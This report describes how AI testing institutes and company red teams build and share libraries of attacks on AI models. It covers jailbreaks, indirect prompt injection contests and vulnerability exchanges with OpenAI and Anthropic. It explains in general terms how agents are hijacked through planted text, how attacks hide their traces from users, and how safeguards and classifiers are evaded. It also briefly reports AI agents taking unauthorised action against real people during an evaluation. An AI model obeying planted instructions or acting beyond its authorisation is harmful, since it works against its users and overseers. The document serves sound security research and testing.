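# Shared attack libraries between national AI testing bodies and industry red teams

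## What shared attack libraries are and who uses them

A shared attack library is a collection of attacks on AI models that more than one organisation uses for testing. Each entry records an attack, its goal and its result, so that testers can rerun it on another model or on a later version of the same one. Most of this testing is done by the institutes that governments have set up since 2023 to study advanced AI, and by security teams at the companies that build it. Private testing firms work with both.

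Shared attack libraries support red teaming (adversarial testing), which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. While ordinary quality checks cover typical use, a red team tries what a determined and malicious user might do, hoping to find the failures before such a user does.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also filter what users type and what the model answers. Measures like these, meant to stop misuse, are called safeguards, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past them. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. This makes it far more serious, because an attacker doesn't have to start again for each question. Universal jailbreaks also no longer depend on human effort,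 since the AI Security Institute announced in February 2026, in *Updates on AISI's work*, an automated technique that generates them against the best-defended systems.

An indirect prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim rather than the attacker. For example, a user might ask an AI agent (a model that can act, for instance by reading mail or browsing the web) to summarise their email, and one message might contain a hidden instruction that the agent follows instead of the user's request. This can happen because the model receives the request and the stranger's email as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell which part it should obey.

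Testers usually report results as an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, under a stated rule for what counts as success. The choice of rule can greatly change the rate. Suppose a tester runs 200 attacks once each and 10 succeed, a rate of 5%. The tester then runs every attack ten times and counts it as a success if any try works. If each attack has an independent 5% chance on every try, the expected rate rises to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If instead ten of the attacks always work and the other 190 never do, the rate stays at 5% however many tries the tester allows. Running each attack once cannot distinguish a model of the first kind from one of the second, though an attacker with time to retry would find the first much easier to break.

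A person, a simple automatic check, or a second language model also has to judge whether each attempt worked. A model may appear to comply but produce useless text, and judges will differ on whether that counts as a success. If the judge is a language model, its reliability needs testing too. The British institute, usually called UK AISI, published a statistical framework for that purpose in 2025.

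### Five things that organisations share

"Sharing attacks" can mean sharing any of five things, which differ considerably in how useful they are to a tester and how dangerous they are if misused.

A catalog (taxonomy) lists named classes of attack, such as "indirect prompt injection", without including the attacks themselves. Well-known public examples include MITRE's ATLAS and the risk lists of the software-security group OWASP. A catalog gives testers a common vocabulary and helps them notice when they have skipped a whole class. Publishing one is fairly safe because nobody can run it against a model.

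Datasets contain ready-to-run attacks, or the harmful requests that testers combine with attacks. They save the most labour and carry the most risk. Criminals can use a working attack as easily as testers can. A published dataset may also end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intended it, which makes the model's score on that dataset misleading. This is called contamination. The usual remedy is a held-out set, a portion of the test items that developers never see and that the owner therefore cannot share with everyone.

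Governments have shared software for running tests more openly than any other kind of material. UK AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, as open source in April 2024. Inspect sends prompts to a model, gives an agent tools to use and scores the answers. That November, UK AISI also released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, some of them in the United States. In June 2026 UK AISI opened up more of its research software as an "Engineering Playbook". Sharing this software is not the same as sharing attacks, because two institutes can both run Inspect without having any attacks in common.

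Findings about one model are narrower and usually confidential. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers non-public prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. UK AISI reported in its review of 2025 that such work with OpenAI and Anthropic had found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. These findings are very useful to the company concerned, but less useful to others once the company has fixed the vulnerability.

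The fifth kind is scoring rules, which set how many attempts to allow, what counts as success, who judges, and how to state uncertainty. Ten governments' testing bodies, organised as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), have made these rules their main joint product. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a list of agreed practices and open questions in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The Network's fuller guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It covers the automated evaluation of language models in general, so it can apply to more than attacks.

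As of December 2026, no single official attack library shared by all these parties is public. UK AISI's index of its work up to late October lists tools, evaluations, research and partnerships, but no such library, and NIST's list of recent American output doesn't include one either. A private library may still exist, because governments do some of this work out of public view. For example, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Outsiders can see a good deal of common software, a growing body of common rules, and attacks that particular partners share under specific agreements.

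### What an entry contains

The record below is invented and harmless, but it has the parts that a useful entry needs.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make an email assistant end its summary with the word "pineapple" |
| Attack class | Indirect prompt injection |
| Target model and version | ExampleMail Assistant 2.1, with access to the inbox switched on |
| Date | 4 November 2026 |
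| Attempts | 20 |
| Outcome | 3 successes (attack success rate 15%) |
| Judge | Automatic check for the word, confirmed by one person |
| Sensitivity level | Low: any tester may receive it |

Most of these fields show what a result applies to and whether it is still current. Companies often update models and filters, sometimes without changing the product's name, so testers have to repeat an attack that succeeded against version 2.1 to learn whether it works against version 2.2. The date helps identify what was tested when the version label doesn't. "Access to the inbox switched on" belongs in the record because without that access the model has no emails to read and the attack cannot begin.

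The number of attempts shows how far to trust the success rate. Three successes in 20 attempts give a rate of 15%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 36%. A second laboratory that repeats the test and gets 30% has not contradicted the first, but a reader can't tell that without knowing the number of attempts.

The judge's task is easy here because the word either appears or doesn't. It is much harder when the goal is dangerous technical help, because somebody must decide whether an answer would really have helped. That decision takes expertise, and two organisations may judge the same transcript differently.

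A real entry would also include the text of the attack or a pointer to it, and the sensitivity level determines who receives that part. For a dangerous attack, an organisation might share the rest of the row but withhold the text. Recipients would then know that a class of attack works on a class of system without having the means to repeat it, but they would also be unable to check the claim.

### The parties in December 2026

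UK AISI was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Cabinet Office, though older documents place it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which existed until 2026. Its official page gives its mission as providing governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it also develops and tests mitigations. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth*, a parliamentary report published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists this lack of statutory access among ten gaps in the UK's framework and notes that the institute is not a regulator. The gap affected the institute's work that autumn when, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House reportedly asked American developers to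 withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days. By 12 October the institute was again testing the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its current name matches the vocabulary of an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements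 with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and other covert behaviour.

CAISSI's legal status and independence are less settled than that description suggests. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the center into law. In November, an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), said the center's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Companies deciding whether to share their worst vulnerabilities with the center have reason to care who else will see them.

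The Network's ten members are the European Union and government bodies from Britain, France, the United States, Canada, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It is a forum for exchange and has no authority over developers, but its members run some tests together. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* covers one exercise on testing models in many languages and another on testing agents. Members have different reasons for taking part. The British government talks about public trust, while NIST's announcement of the agreed practices presents American participation as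 a way to promote innovation, advance US interests and "counter authoritarian influence".

Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is backed by binding law. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine their developers. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to conduct and document adversarial testing.

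Company red teams are employees who attack their own employer's models. They have no public legal status and ordinarily no duty to tell outsiders what they find, beyond what the law or a contract requires of the company. They have the best view of the system because they can see safeguards before release and know which ones have changed recently. UK AISI has partnerships with several of the companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The companies also work with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, a private industry association with no regulatory power. Its members are leading developers that have agreed to exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities.

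Private testers work under contract or in research partnerships. Gray Swan, a security startup, is known for its public attack competitions, and an exercise on AI agents that it ran with UK AISI identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. Apollo Research and Irregular also test models. Clients decide what these testers can access and publish, which worries some observers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, published in September 2026, proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, arguing that safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". This is mostly right, though "entirely" is too strong, because UK AISI and CAISI also test models, but only with the companies' consent.

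### Why they share, and what remains in doubt

The plainest motive for sharing is cost. Building test software and finding good attacks both take skilled people, who are scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect that new testing firms could enter the market much more cheaply if Inspect became the established standard. Another motive is coverage. No single institute has fluent speakers of every language in which a model might misbehave, or specialists in every field where it might do harm, and a company's own staff may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the safeguards.

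Companies also want comparable results. The business magazine Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to UK AISI but repeated their objections to the lack of standardisation between it and its US counterpart. A developer that passes one institute's test and does badly on another's learns little if the two used different attacks and rules. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with developers as a way to inform governments about risk and to help companies strengthen their systems. When testers report a vulnerability directly to the company, the company can fix it quickly, before many people learn of it.

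These motives conflict. Results are comparable only if everyone runs the same attacks and repeats them the next year, but people have to keep trying different attacks to improve coverage. Quick repair makes the library less useful for testing, because once a developer has fixed the faults behind its entries, a good score on them shows mainly that the repairs worked.

It is unclear whether shared material works across organisations. That depends partly on transfer, which is the success of an attack found on one model or task when used on another. An attack that defeats one company's filter may not work on a competitor's, and a test that gives 15% in one laboratory may give a different result in another for reasons unrelated to the model. It is also unclear whether the common catalogs, tools and rules are becoming a standard test that developers prepare for and regulators accept, without anyone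 having formally decided that they should.

Sharing attacks may narrow what gets tested. If many testers rely on the same attacks, tools or judges, they share the same blind spots, which is known as a testing monoculture. Real attackers aren't limited to the library and can use adaptive attacks, which are devised or adjusted for a particular defense. A developer could block every attack in a large library and still have a model that someone could break after studying its safeguards for a week.

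## Collecting attacks through joint competitions

Since 2024, institutes and companies have found many of their attacks through public competitions. An organiser puts AI models online, sets harmful tasks that the models should not carry out, and pays members of the public who get the models to do them. The organiser records the attempts, and the attack library is drawn from that record.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Gray Swan ran in late 2025, is a well-documented example. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by trying to hijack agents running on 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Anthropic had proposed the competition, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and UK AISI and CAISI (now CAISSI) commented on the scenarios and the scoring. UK AISI and several AI companies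 sponsored the competition.

### From an attempt to a library entry

The organisers began by writing 41 scenarios. Each has an ordinary task for the agent, a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, a harmful action the attacker wants, and a test of whether the attack succeeded. In 18 scenarios the agent uses tools such as a shopping site or a home-automation system, in 15 it writes code, and in 8 it operates a computer through screenshots. The harmful action is always close to the agent's real work. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read so that the user misses the deadline. An attack usually also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer to the user to count as a success.

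Participants did not know which models they were attacking, because the website gave every model a false name and shuffled the names separately for each person. Otherwise, a ranking of the models would partly reflect which company's models people most wanted to break.

Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, revise the attack and try again, submitting it for judging only when it seemed to have worked. In most scenarios, an attack then had to pass two checks. A conventional program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's visible answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model. The program's verdict is more reliable because it is based on what the agent did. The pass mark is less well supported because the organisers carried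 it over from earlier contests and did not tune it on this data.

After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. The published rates for each model are based on attempts and range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Working attacks that nobody submitted count as failures, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

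The organisers used a crude method to remove duplicates. They compared a digital fingerprint of each text with those of the other texts aimed at the same model and scenario. This removed exact copies but left near copies in, because changing a single comma gives a text a new fingerprint.

The last step was to select a benchmark, a fixed set of attacks to run against other models. Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which gave 2,679 attacks. The cap keeps the easiest targets from filling the whole set, but models with few successful attacks still contribute less. Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed 344 attacks and Claude Opus 4.5 only 44. Most of the attacks in the full benchmark were therefore found on less robust models.

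### Who received the attacks

UK AISI and CAISI received the full data. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that this allows them to run the whole benchmark without Gray Swan's help. CAISI said in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it would use the data to advise on future competitions and improve its own measurements.

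The participating companies received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but not the attacks on competitors' closed models. Dziemian explains that the withheld attacks serve as a held-out set for later tests.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran the benchmark, the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%. Attacks on weak models hardly ever worked on strong ones, and none of those that had beaten Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded against Opus. Under this split, Anthropic and the two institutes therefore hold the attacks most likely to break a rival's model, which the rival does not have, while the makers of the strongest models learn rather little from the open-weight attacks that everyone receives.

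The public received the scenarios, the judging system and the software, along with 95 attacks, about 1% of the successful ones. Gray Swan considered these 95 safe to publish because they had all worked on the Qwen model but failed on every closed model in the reruns. This selection rule doesn't protect people who run Qwen. It also makes the public sample unrepresentative, because it excludes every attack that could beat a closed model. A university group that tests a new defense on these 95 would learn little about the attacks that broke GPT-5, but it can ask Gray Swan to run an evaluation on the full benchmark.

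Gray Swan also holds the full attack library, and it sells testing. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, partly on attack techniques from its competition platform. A developer without access to the library can therefore still pay for a test that draws on it. Shade makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Reflection AI cautions about comparing models by their Shade results, because Gray Swan trained Shade's prompt-injection component against Claude models.

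### Why the successes kept coming

Dziemian and colleagues plotted each model's running total of successful attacks against the number of attempts and found a roughly straight line for all 13 models. If a model had only a few weaknesses, participants would have found most of them early and successes would have become rarer. About 60 of the 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, and if the line had continued, another 12,000 would have produced about 60 more. The contest did not find every attack that works, so the library contains only a sample of them.

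The straight line may be less alarming than it looks, because the total counts different texts, which may exploit the same weakness. Someone who had found a working attack could change a few words, aim it at another scenario and score again. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this kind of reuse explains why the line steepened for some models partway through. The organisers also spread the scenarios over successive waves, which gave participants fresh targets. Three weeks of steady success show that the attackers had not run out of working texts, but not how many separate weaknesses they had found.

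The clearest case of reuse is a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that one participant wrote from a single template. With small changes of wording, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. This is partly good news for a shared library, because a tester can easily check many products with one template. The template's success on models from different companies also points to a common weakness, which CAISI suggests may be a flaw in how models follow instructions.

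The same template can also distort a library, because its 63 rows look like separate findings but may all be one. If a developer trains its model to resist the template, the model's score improves in about half of the scenarios, even if every other weakness remains. If the library also recorded which attacks belong to the same family, testers could count families as well as rows.

An attack recorded as successful also may not work again. The organisers had judged each attack only once per model, and many successful ones failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. Attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. In another of its contests, Gray Swan used a stricter test that required an attack to succeed in every one of several cases, and about 7% of submissions passed.

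Rerunning a library's attacks allows testing of models that did not exist during the contest. 16% of the benchmark attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had devised these attacks for other models, and nobody in the contest had spent three weeks adapting attacks to Gemini 3 Pro, so the 16% does not measure how often attacks adapted to it would succeed.

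### Closed and open collections

The Arena followed two competitions whose organisers made different choices about the institutes' role and the release of data. The larger was the Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025). UK AISI sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, and almost 2,000 people took part for $171,800 in prizes. The challenge produced the 62,000 "vulnerabilities" often quoted for Gray Swan's work with UK AISI. These are successful attempts, so the figure again includes repeated texts and attacks that exploit the same weakness.

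In this contest, automated judges gave the first verdict, and participants who disagreed could appeal to human experts from the institutes. Such appeals give participants some protection against a bad automated judge. They also give institute staff practice in deciding what counts as a success, which they must do whenever they test a model themselves. Gray Swan (2025) announced the American institute as a co-judge on 2 April, only four days before the contest ended.

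Attacks succeeded against all 22 models in the challenge, in every kind of scenario the organisers set. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 27.1% for indirect prompt injections and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. These rates are per user session, whereas the Arena's are per attempt. The challenge had 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4% per attempt, which is close to the Arena's 3.2%. This similarity means little, however, because the models, scenarios and tests of success were different.

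Zou and colleagues used a stricter automated judge to choose 4,700 of the successful attacks. They planned to publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, to discourage both misuse and training on known attacks. The selected attacks broke most models in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 queries, including two models that had not been in the contest. In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou put the share of attacks that transferred at 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

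Microsoft's LLMail-Inject was a contest in which participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorised email. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) released all the data, the code and the details of the defenses. *LLMail-Inject*, their paper, contrasts this with two other contests, whose organisers had published either none of the attacks or only some of the weaker ones.

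| | LLMail-Inject | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2024 to April 2025, in two phases | March to April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Participants | 839 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 461,640 | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Models attacked | 2 | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | One email assistant, at four levels of difficulty | 44 | 41 |
| Successes | About 3,000 different texts that beat both model and defenses | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
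| Attacks released to the public | All, including 208,095 different texts | Benchmark on a private leaderboard | 95 |

Full release was easier for Microsoft than it would have been for the others. In most of the contest, the forbidden action was sending the word "confirmation" to a made-up address, and at the hardest level it was leaking an invented profit forecast. Nothing in the texts would teach a reader to make a weapon. Microsoft also ran the contest on two fairly small models, so it was not publishing ways to break its best product.

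Releasing the attacks still carried a risk, because many of them also worked on other models. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on other models, 47% succeeded against GPT-5 mini and 32% against Meta SecAlign, which Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection. On earlier, narrower benchmarks, fewer than 5% of attacks had succeeded against SecAlign. That gap is a good argument for publishing, since any outsider can now repeat the test that revealed it, but criminals can download the same file. Abdelnabi and colleagues also had a language model sort the successful attacks into types and use these to write 500 new ones. Ninety of the new attacks worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2, so the collection can be used to generate working attacks that no participant wrote.

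LLMail-Inject also handled near copies better. Before the second phase, the organisers blocked anything too similar to the first-phase attacks or to automatic paraphrases of them, so participants had to find something new. Participants also faced defenses that Microsoft had strengthened after studying the first phase, and they knew which ones they were facing. This is much closer to an adaptive attack than replaying a fixed list, and a library built this way probably holds more distinct ideas for its size. However, the library is narrow because every attack in it was written for an email assistant.

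### The rounds of 2026

Gray Swan promised to repeat the Arena every quarter, with new scenarios and current models, so that the library would not become outdated. It has run rounds more often than that in 2026. Reflection AI lists one in the first quarter and others in April, June, July and August. CAISI had similarly concluded from its own experiments on hijacked agents that shared test frameworks need continual expansion.

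In October Gray Swan opened a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that new scenarios would appear each week until 2 November. The prize fund was more than seven times that of the 2025 Arena, which paid less than $5 for each successful attack.

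Spending may have risen partly because good attackers are harder to find. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people were able and willing to attack leading models as the work became more technical. The best performer on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots, but setting up an attack on an agent now takes considerably more technical skill. Gray Swan has added beginners' exercises and training certificates to bring in new people. It also runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards. Attacks from those contests may be among the most valuable, and outsiders cannot know who holds them.

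OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes current red teaming as a bottleneck and presents a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks automatically, with the aim of depending less on people. Automation could make a library grow much faster than competitions do. It is less certain that automation would also make the library more varied, since one automated attacker may repeat similar kinds of attacks, just as one person does.

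The newest competition results come from Hazard Hunt, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives attack success rates per attempt for 24 models, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range resembles that of the 2025 Arena, 0.5% to 8.5%, but comparing the two doesn't show whether models have improved, because the models are different and people have had another year to get better at attacking them. Measuring progress would require testing old and new models side by side against the same attackers. Gray Swan counts 19 competitions since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models.

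### Biases in the method

Participants chose what to attack, and in the 2025 Arena the 50 most active users accounted for about 88% of the activity. The collection therefore largely reflects how about 50 people think about attacking AI. Four of the five most widely reusable templates each came from a single person. Even a government that receives all of the data gets a narrower range of methods than 464 independent attackers would provide. This concentration could start a testing monoculture well before any two institutes run the same test.

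The ranking of models is more reliable than this might suggest. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the success rate of attacks on a model and how many attackers it had. But the number of attackers doesn't measure their skill or persistence. People may have given up sooner on models that kept refusing, so the strongest models may also have faced the least determined attacks.

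Arena participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the conversation leading up to the attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A criminal who plants text on a web page usually has to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That claim is too strong because the rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a skilled attacker could do much better. Participants also could plant text in only one place and could not follow up on the agent's reply, and a real attacker might not have these limits.

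The tested systems also differed from commercial products. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any separate filters, and they ran most models without extended reasoning. Filters would probably have stopped some of the attacks. A regulator assessing a product would have to rerun the library against the product as sold.

Four sponsors, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, helped to design the Arena's scenarios and had models in the contest. Anthropic, which proposed the contest, had the model that performed best. Giving the models false names prevents participants from favouring a company, but it does not limit a company's influence over what participants attack.

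Outright rigging looks unlikely, because Amazon also helped with the scenarios and 51% of the benchmark attacks succeeded against its Nova 1 Premier, the second-worst result. A subtler bias is more plausible, since a company suggesting scenarios will tend to choose dangers that it has already thought about and perhaps trained its models to resist. The coding scenarios, which the organisers built from real transcripts of coding agents, had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5% compared with 4.8% for tool use. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because they resembled the models' safety training. A danger that no sponsor had considered would be missing from the scenarios, and so from the library. UK AISI and CAISI are well placed to fill that gap by writing some of the scenarios themselves and keeping them secret from the companies until the contest opens.

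## Exchanging findings between a government institute and a company

Competitions collect attacks on many models at once from anyone who enters. When an institute works with a single company, its testers see much more of the system and return after each repair to attack it again. The best-documented exchanges of this kind date from 2025 and are described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September. Both companies had voluntary agreements with UK AISI and CAISI. Companies have an obvious reason to put tests of their own products in a good light, but UK AISI published only a short statement and referred readers to the company accounts for the details.

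### What the companies gave the testers

OpenAI gave UK AISI access to early safeguards, less guarded models, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It let the testers read the written reasoning of the models it uses to monitor for dangerous content. It turned off selected safeguards and the system that bans suspicious accounts during testing.

Turning off one safeguard helps because safeguards usually run in sequence. If the model refuses a request, the filter after it has nothing to catch, so the tester learns nothing about the filter. Turning off refusals lets the tester attack the filter separately. The monitor's written reasoning also saves time because it can show the tester why an attempt failed.

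Anthropic gave both institutes a range of model versions, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and refine it against progressively stronger defenses. They could also compare a jailbroken answer with the unprotected model's fully helpful one to check whether it was just as useful or only sounded compliant. They also had live scores from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a separate defense system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. They could see from a falling score that a change had helped even when the classifier still blocked the attack, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only whether an attempt got through.

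All this makes testing faster but the results harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for a criminal to find without the same access and skill. That is fair, but a patient attacker may have months to make up for the missing information, whereas UK AISI had to move on to the next model.

Access on this scale also gives the institute use of powerful systems, and a company deciding how much to share now has a past incident to consider. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation during a routine cyber evaluation. On 1 October it described security changes to its testing environment and acknowledged that work remained.

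### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, so that CAISI's team could learn how the system was built. The team later attacked the released version and, in July 2025, found two new conventional software vulnerabilities. CAISI at first thought that neither was useful to an attacker because other security measures would block attempts to exploit them.

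CAISI then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack. The combination got past OpenAI's AI-based protections and succeeded about 50% of the time in a proof of concept, though OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites the user had logged into. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

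If CAISI had recorded the two flaws separately and moved on, both would have entered the attack library as harmless. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the early dismissal to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's own account attributes it to CAISI. Either way, specialists misjudged a real weakness, and they found out only because the same team understood both software security and AI.

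OpenAI could probably repair the flaw quickly because it was a software bug, with a definite cause that engineers could remove. The tendency of models to follow planted instructions has no single cause, and months later participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena were still hijacking agents on every model in the contest. OpenAI's fix was well worth making because it closed one route from a hijacked agent to the user's accounts, but it could hardly have stopped hijacking in general.

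### Rounds of attack and repair

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted much longer, from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks against prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations when earlier results warranted further tests.

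UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports with OpenAI. Depending on where the fault lay, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained some of its classifiers. Several faults were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material enter or leave without passing through moderation. A tester who attacked only the model would not have found these faults, no matter how large the library of jailbreaks.

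OpenAI also kept a set of the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against its monitoring system, in effect a small shared attack library, and used it both to improve the system and to measure the improvement. A defense looks stronger than it is when tested on the attacks that shaped it, so UK AISI's continued search for new attacks was the better check. OpenAI reports that by the end of the period, the institute considered the full system substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks still existed, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

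OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests, so UK AISI could only count the flags. The claim that a ban would have come in time is therefore a reasonable prediction rather than a test result. An attacker might also spread the work over many accounts.

CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. The teams were in daily contact during critical phases. Some of the attacks used prompt injection against the classifiers, and Anthropic patched the weaknesses they exploited. Others disguised harmful content, which led Anthropic to improve its detection of disguised material in general.

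One universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's standard detection methods, and Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards to address the whole class of vulnerability. A patch may stop the recorded attack but leave close variants working, whereas a redesign should stop those too. Testers can confirm this only by writing new variants, since the original text would fail after either kind of fix.

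### When the retest fails

The exchange is complete only when someone outside the company has attacked the repaired system. In April 2026, UK AISI couldn't complete this step for GPT-5.5. It had spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak against the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in long agent sessions. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the version it then gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

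OpenAI had other evidence from separate campaigns by outside red teams, in which the final launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that the testers had found and verified. But those campaigns involved different attacks by different people, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the updates helped against the attack UK AISI had found. OpenAI disclosed the problem in the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). Without that disclosure, outsiders would probably have assumed that the retest had gone ahead.

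OpenAI has since made repeated testing more routine. In July, it described a process for GPT-5.6 in which it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. By September, it was checking GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which software engineers call regression testing. An institute's finding therefore stays useful after the repair, because the company can use it to check whether the fault has returned in a later model.

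### What flows back, and to whom

Companies also give institutes some of what they know about weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic lists "documented vulnerabilities" and safeguards reports among the material it shared, and these helped testers focus on promising areas. This is the clearest public evidence of a company passing its own findings to an institute. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the documents contained working attacks or only described them.

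OpenAI's list has no such item, although OpenAI does supply harmful requests. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 counted as universal because it worked on all the queries that OpenAI had chosen. In attack library terms, the company contributed the goals and the institute the attack. This arrangement usefully tests the policy that the company has promised to enforce, but it has the same weakness as the sponsors' scenarios in the Arena, because it leaves out any danger that OpenAI hadn't thought of.

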